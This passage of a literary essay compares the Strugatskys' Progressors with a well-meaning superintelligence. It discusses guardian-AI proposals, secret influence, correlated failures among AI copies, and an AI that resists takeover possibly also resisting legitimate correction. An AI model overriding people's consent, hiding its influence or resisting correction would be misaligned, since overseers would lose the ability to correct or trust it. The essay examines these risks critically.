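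In a 1986 review of the novel, quoted by Tereshchenko, the critic Aleksandr Shalganov called the Ludens the new Progressors and their secret experiments a sad parody of Rumata's noble efforts. On this reading, no version of Progressorship works, however good the technology. The parallel holds for the experiments but not for what follows, because Progressors want to improve the people they live among and most Ludens want to get away from them.

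In a 1991 article, Boris put his hope in education. He wrote that either people would learn to raise children for whom free creative work is the greatest pleasure in life, or each generation would repeat the one before. His point was about Earth, but it also applies to Arkanar, where Rumata expected a new tyrant to replace any he removed.

Boris Strugatsky made his fullest statement about Progressors in 1999. He said that he and Arkady had often written that nothing can be changed, but that some people feel ill unless they try to change the world. They know that they will fail and get only "bumps and bruises" for it, but they can't resist trying. He said that these people are the Progressors, and that they have nothing to do with glib revolutionaries who lead nations around with an iron hand.

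Tereshchenko sums this up by calling Progressors "progress-maniacs", which is much less kind than the passage he quotes from Boris, who sounds fond of them. Boris also describes them more gloomily than the novels do, where Kornei's colleagues end a war and Maxim destroys the Centre. In his 1999 description, the Progressors themselves suffer most of the harm from their efforts, but in the novels most of it falls on other people.

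### The word outside the novels

Anybody who wants to push a society forward can be called a Progressor, and Šindelář suggests Peter the Great and Lenin. He thinks aid workers and missionaries from rich countries fit the novels better, because many are sincere but still damage the societies they enter. He also mentions the two Cold War superpowers, each trying to remake other countries in its own image, and warns that people who try to civilise barbarians often only become barbarians themselves. These comparisons are useful for thinking about the books, but they are not evidence that aid workers or superpowers took anything from the Strugatskys.

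Some alleged links between the novels and Soviet history are probably coincidences. The critic Sergei Pereslegin noticed that the brothers' first novel opens on 18 August 1991, the day he gives for the start of the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Tereshchenko thinks it is no accident that Lev Abalkin shares a surname with the Soviet economist Leonid Abalkin, but the character has nothing to do with economics.

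The economists who brought markets to Russia in the 1990s would be obvious people to call Progressors, since they were few, sure of their theory and in a hurry. Tereshchenko comes close to this when he says that Konstantin Lopushanskii, who directed the 2006 film of *The Ugly Swans*, equates the Progressor with the new capitalists. But Lopushanskii doesn't mention Progressors in the remarks Tereshchenko quotes. He is talking about the brilliant children in the novel, and he jokes bitterly about how perestroika, Gorbachev's programme of reform, ended. He says that a film true to history would have to show the intellectuals of perestroika meeting the bright future they had worked for, which would turn out to be a gang of skinheads who thank their daddies for fighting for them.

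In his most ambitious claim, Tereshchenko suggests that science fiction was one of many things that gave dissidents and Party officials a language for perestroika. He is thinking of pluralism. Humans cannot understand, absorb or defeat the Wanderers and the Ludens, so they have to learn to live beside them. A reader who had accepted this about such beings might come to accept it about political opponents.

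The idea is attractive but difficult to prove. He says himself that these images came from Western science of the 1950s and 1960s, so a well-read official could have found them there without reading a novel. The timing is also tight for the Ludens, who reached readers only in 1985 and 1986, as the reforms were starting, though the Wanderers had appeared earlier. The best evidence would be an official borrowing a phrase from the Strugatskys or saying that they had changed his mind. Radzikhovskii and Popov come closest, but both wrote more than a decade after perestroika began.

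The influence on other fiction is easier to see. Since the early 1990s, Russian writers have produced stories about the *popadanets*, a person from present-day Russia who ends up in another time. Tereshchenko sees the popadanets as a new version of the Progressor and traces the figure back to Saul, the deserter in *Escape Attempt*. Critics have linked many of these stories to the political right, and Tereshchenko complains that the writers have hijacked the Progressor for people who want the old repressive state back.

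## The comparison with a well-meaning superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that could outthink people at practically everything. Most people who worry about one expect it to be indifferent to humans. A smaller literature covers what could go wrong even if it meant well, and readers of the Strugatskys will find much of this familiar. In both, someone far more capable wants to help people and is probably right about many things, but hasn't asked them whether they want the help.

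People who point out the likeness may mean that the novels influenced thinking about AI, or only that the Strugatskys posed the same problem earlier. There is very little evidence of influence. It is easier to show that the Strugatskys came first, but only if the problems are the same.

### Influence or resemblance

In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, Friederich (2023) traces the argument about dangerous AI from the mathematician Norbert Wiener through Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and several later writers. This lineage includes no novels. Scholars seldom cite fiction they read when young, so this doesn't rule out influence from the Strugatskys, but it gives no reason to assume any.

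Russians who write about technology do quote the Strugatskys. *Фальсифицированная реальность* (Golyshko, 2023), a technology analyst's article about how information technology affects citizens, begins with lines from *Hard to Be a God*. The speaker is Father Kabani, a drunken inventor in Arkanar who devised barbed wire to keep off wolves and has discovered that the authorities want it to fence in convicts at the mines. The lines suit an article on technology in the wrong hands, but Kabani is a local man, and his complaint has nothing to do with Progressors.

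Better evidence would be an AI researcher saying that Rumata or Sikorski had changed how he thought about machines. Without that, the comparison is an interpretation readers made afterwards. The likeness could also come from older sources, since philosophers argued about wise guardians long before computers or Soviet novels existed.

Sergeev and Sergeeva (2023) write in *Искусственный интеллект и человек* that science fiction had already touched on many of the problems AI researchers raised between 2000 and 2020. That is surely true of science fiction in general, but it doesn't show that the Progressors are a good example of this.

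Tereshchenko offers some scholarly support for grouping aliens with machines. He uses the word "alterity" for an Other that is powerful and incomprehensible, and he gives a mega-computer and an alien superintelligence as examples. Gomel had distinguished three outcomes when humans meet such a being: coercion, assimilation and mutual alteration. Tereshchenko adds a fourth, in which the encounter changes the humans profoundly but they can't affect the Other at all.

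That describes the Wanderers and the Ludens well but fits the Progressors badly, because the people they work among can argue with them, make them feel guilty and occasionally kill them. Tereshchenko is also classifying images in fiction, so his scheme can't show that a real AI would be incomprehensible. The novels contain two different comparisons with AI. Rumata resembles an AI guardian that people could understand if it told them the truth, while the Ludens resemble one that people could not understand even then.

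### Proposals for a guardian

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, rather than simply obey people's present wishes. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act only where those wishes agreed.

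The Progressors do something similar, but crudely. They believe every society would choose communism once it had lived long enough, so they feel entitled to hurry it along. Yudkowsky's AI would have to find out where people's wishes lead instead of assuming the answer. It might do little in Arkanar. Doctor Budakh and Arata would presumably agree that Budakh should not be in a torture chamber, but Budakh wants the gods to go away and Arata wants their weapons, and it isn't obvious that more knowledge would resolve their disagreement.

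The result depends on how the AI extrapolates. "Grown up further together" could mean a few centuries of free argument or something like the boarding school in Anyudin. These upbringings could lead to different answers, and somebody has to choose which one the AI will imagine before it starts work.

Ben Goertzel's 2012 proposal for an "AI Nanny" is more modest and in some ways more alarming. He imagined an AI only somewhat cleverer than human beings, with control of worldwide surveillance and robots. It would prevent people from building anything too dangerous until they understood such technology better. Its job would be much like that of COMCON-2, which enforces the World Council's bans on research but has to rely on human agents who pick locks.

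Both proposals belong to the history of the subject, and no one is carrying them out. They are useful here because they assume that the guardian has good intentions, as the Strugatskys mostly assumed of Earth.

### The obedient machine

One alternative to a well-meaning superintelligence is an AI with no views of its own about what is good for people, which simply tries to do what its operators want. Researchers call this intent alignment. Friederich argues that it would be dangerous even if it worked perfectly, because it would give enormous power to whoever operated the AI.

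He describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. Operators could use the AI as a weapon, more precisely than anyone could use a nuclear arsenal. They could use it to set up a dictatorship that no rival, foreign or domestic, could remove. Or a dictator could hand over more and more decisions to the AI because it made them better than he did, until he could no longer take them back. Good operators would only postpone the trouble, since power may corrupt them and they will have successors.

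Friederich borrows Bostrom's distinction between the risk of moving from one state of affairs to another and the risk of staying in one. An AI with the wrong goals is mainly dangerous during the transition, and that danger falls once people learn to build obedient AI, but obedient AI is itself dangerous for as long as it exists.

The closest thing to this in the Noon Universe is the control centre on Saraksh, which broadcasts whatever its owner likes. Sikorski meant to use it against an invasion, while Smarty wanted to rule alone. Friederich's argument supports Maxim's decision that nobody should have such a thing, however decent the current owner, but not blowing the centre up without warning.

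Friederich may be too sure that misuse is inevitable. He considers a world in which several operators keep one another in check, as nuclear powers do, and doubts that it would be stable, partly because an AI could attack in ways that are easy to deny. This is a reasonable worry but not a proof, and much of his case depends on it.

His alternative is AI that is deliberately not obedient. It would respect human and civil rights, contribute to people's welfare and resist anyone who tried to take it over. He compares it to a constitutional court and to a university, which works best when powerful people can't make it serve their own ends. He accepts that such an AI would need its own goals and that some might be odd, such as a preference for or against people living in big cities. He calls the arrangement symbiosis because people would satisfy some of the AI's preferences in return for its help.

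Such an AI would be a benevolent guardian, like Tenin, the teacher in *Noon*. To avoid the problem of the transmitters, Friederich therefore has to take on the problem of the Progressors.

### Asking permission

Glumov complained that the gods came without asking. Goertzel anticipated something like this complaint, and wanted his Nanny to have a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would firmly oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This is better than nothing, but the Nanny would have to guess how people would vote. Earth could have followed the same rule on Giganda without consulting any Gigandans, since most of them would probably have voted to end the war.

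An AI that works among people who speak its language needs to guess less, because it can ask them. Asking is the most obvious remedy for Glumov's complaint, but it works only if people can still say no.

A guardian that could win nearly any argument might ask permission every time and always get it. Sikorski would have had a similar difficulty getting meaningful consent on Saraksh while the towers stood. Argument is far better than the towers' radiation, since a person can check an argument and reject it. It would help if someone equally persuasive argued the other side, but that couldn't be a copy of the same system with the same aims.

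### Working in secret

A Progressor has to hide what he is. If Rumata had told people in Arkanar that he came from another planet, they might have burned him or prayed to him, and either would have ended his work. An AI has no such excuse, because its users generally know they are dealing with a machine. But it could still conceal its purpose or how it is influencing them.

In the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in 2026, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

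Tenin would fail this test. He set his pupils on Walter to gain five hours, and the trick depended on their not knowing why. Kornei's colleagues would fail it on a larger scale. A strict rule against hidden influence would abolish Progressorship as the novels describe it and leave Earth with open embassies, medical aid and argument, at least on planets where visitors could safely reveal who they were. Without secret agents, Dang's mother might still have died in the air raid, but people the agents saved might have died too. An AI would give up less under this rule, because few good purposes require it to take on a false identity, such as a duke's master of the hunt.

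Under the constitution, Claude should object or decline to take part if it disagrees with what people are asking for, and for now it should avoid drastic or irreversible action on its own judgement. Part of the reasoning is that an AI may lack context, may be the target of deception, and can reach a harmful conclusion through a series of steps that each look plausible, as Sikorski did when reasoning about Abalkin.

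An agent cautious enough never to do more than object will sometimes watch a preventable disaster happen, as the Institute of Experimental History expected Rumata to do. Rumata could see the streets of Arkanar for himself, and his judgement about Reba was good, but an AI that knows a situation only from what somebody has typed has much less reason to trust its own judgement. A constitution describes how a company hopes its AI will behave, which isn't evidence of how it will behave.

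### What the ants would want

Even an honest guardian who has everyone's permission has to know what would be good for them. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* examines this problem through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. Conitzer asks what serving ants well would mean if they could understand as little of our lives as they do now. He assumes that the humans sincerely follow their instructions, and something still goes wrong in every memoir.

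In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study anything else, so when an epidemic comes they can only keep building and spearing while the colonies collapse. In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom. They enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on huge farms and release them beside the colonies to spear. Nobody could have warned the ants, because ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

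The next three memoirs limit what the humans may do. In one, they may study in their spare time but must keep doing the old jobs. In another, they may only give the ants information, and they can explain where food is but not what an infection is. In the fifth, they may act on what they know as long as the ants could recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal treatment because it is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies die.

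The fifth memoir closely resembles Rumata's job. Rumata may use gold, bribery and a fast horse, all of which people in Arkanar understand, and he gets some scholars over the border while many more die. Conitzer shows both the drawbacks of such a limit and why somebody might want it, since it rules out the anteater farms. On this evidence, the Institute's policy wasn't simply cowardly. But the Institute also broke its own limit when it lent Rumata a helicopter, and Arata has hoped for another ever since.

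In the sixth memoir, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. The humans fill Mars with laboratories and plan to steer the Earth out of danger as the sun changes, for the sake of ants who will never hear about it. (Earth did the opposite with the Pantians, planning to move them to another planet without telling them.) Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to see other planets too, even if that meant a slightly different hill.

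The last memoir is by a spaceship engineer. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has concluded, though its members were divided, that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch the other colonies develop faster. The Council stopped trying to discuss such matters with the ants long ago, and now interprets their behaviour according to several rival theories.

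This is a good joke about extrapolated volition and also a serious objection to it. An ant that could form an opinion about relativity would no longer be much like an ant, so it isn't clear whose wish the Council has discovered. If the Council instead tried to maximise the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of their good. Earth's historians were in the same position when they considered remoralising Arkanar by radio.

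Conitzer says his argument depends on the size of the gap between AI and human understanding. He considers the possibility that people will always be able to follow AI with effort and help, but doubts it. The gap between Rumata and Budakh is very small in comparison. Over a meal, Budakh follows every objection Rumata raises and keeps finding a better proposal. Earth therefore had less excuse for not consulting him than Conitzer's humans have for not consulting ants. In the memoirs, the Ludens are closer to the position of Conitzer's humans, since Logovenko says there are things he cannot explain, but they don't appoint a council to decide what everybody else would like.

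If there are moral facts, a wise enough guardian might know what is good without asking. Conitzer thinks people who believe in such facts could be more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence. But he adds in a footnote that the AI might discover that the right thing is to let humanity slowly die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. Anyone who would object to this wants more from a guardian than moral truth, probably a say in the matter.

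### Correcting the guardian

The people of Arkanar can't dismiss Rumata. They don't know there is anyone to complain to, and the Institute is on another planet. But Earth can recall him, and the people there are not afraid of him. They do recall him, but too late to prevent the massacre.

An AI that guarded all of humanity would have nobody above it except the people it guarded. They would need to be able to change or stop it, but Friederich wants an AI that resists takeover, and a takeover and a correction may look much the same to the AI. If an elected government ordered it to change its policy, it would have to decide whether the order was legitimate. Courts make such decisions too, but parliaments can amend constitutions, judges retire, and courts rely on others to carry out their rulings.

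An AI that anybody in authority could correct would bring back the danger of the transmitters. Anthropic tries to avoid both dangers. Its constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight and not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Claude must still judge whether power is illegitimate, and it could get this wrong, as Maxim did when he mistook Sikorski for an ordinary tyrant despite meaning well.

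Time limits are another safeguard. Goertzel wanted his Nanny to hand control to a more intelligent AI, rather than to human beings, within two hundred years. Nobody alive at the start would live to see whether it did. It may also be impossible to change course once a system is in use. Friederich warns that copies of the first powerful AI could spread quickly, and that the people who controlled it would be reluctant to give up what it had brought them.

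Being able to correct a guardian matters even if it never makes a mistake. If people want to decide their own future as well as be safe and comfortable, a guardian they couldn't remove would fail them. Glumov seems to have felt this, which may be why he said he didn't want the gods' help without giving a further reason.

### Where an AI would differ

Progressors are few, and each is a separate person. When Rumata breaks down and takes up his sword, one city suffers, but other Progressors, such as Don Kondor, don't break down with him. An AI can be copied, and the copies share its faults, so many of them could fail at the same time.

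An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose Earth has 100 agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of turning violent under some severe strain. On average one will do so. If their breakdowns are independent of one another, the chance that all of them turn violent is

(1/100)¹⁰⁰ = 1/10²⁰⁰,

which nobody needs to worry about. Now replace them with 100 exact copies of one system and put them all under the same strain. The average is still one, but either none of them turns violent or all of them do, and the chance of the latter is 1 in 100. Real copies would meet different circumstances, so the truth would lie somewhere in between. A fault might also be easier to find and repair, since testing one copy tells you something about the rest, whereas Earth's doctors learned little about Abalkin by examining Kornei.

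Progressors are also human, like the people they live among. Rumata knows hunger, fear and toothache from experience. Conitzer suggests that an AI might understand everything about people except what it is like to be one. He compares it to a scientist who knows everything about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Such an AI would lack the pity that kept Rumata from letting Arkanar go its own way. It would also lack the rage that sent him to the palace, unless it had picked up something similar from human examples.

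The most hopeful difference is that people are building AI themselves. Nobody in Arkanar could influence how Earth brought up Rumata or refuse to let him land. People can test an AI before they rely on it, argue in public about what it should care about, and decide not to build it. The Ludens are a closer parallel than the Progressors in this respect, because humanity produced them, but it did so unknowingly and never had a chance to decide.

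A few companies and governments are building superintelligence, but most of the people who would live under it have been consulted no more than the peasants of Arkanar were. If it came, some people would have invited it, which is an improvement on Rumata's arrival, but it would also rule those who hadn't.

Finally, the comparison assumes a guardian that already means well. The Strugatskys could assume this because they had given Earth its schools, though even there they had doubts. Giving AI good intentions is an unsolved problem. Friederich thinks AI with catastrophically wrong goals may be the largest global danger of the coming decades. Rumata's story can't help prevent that because, whatever his faults, he cared what happened to the people of Arkanar.
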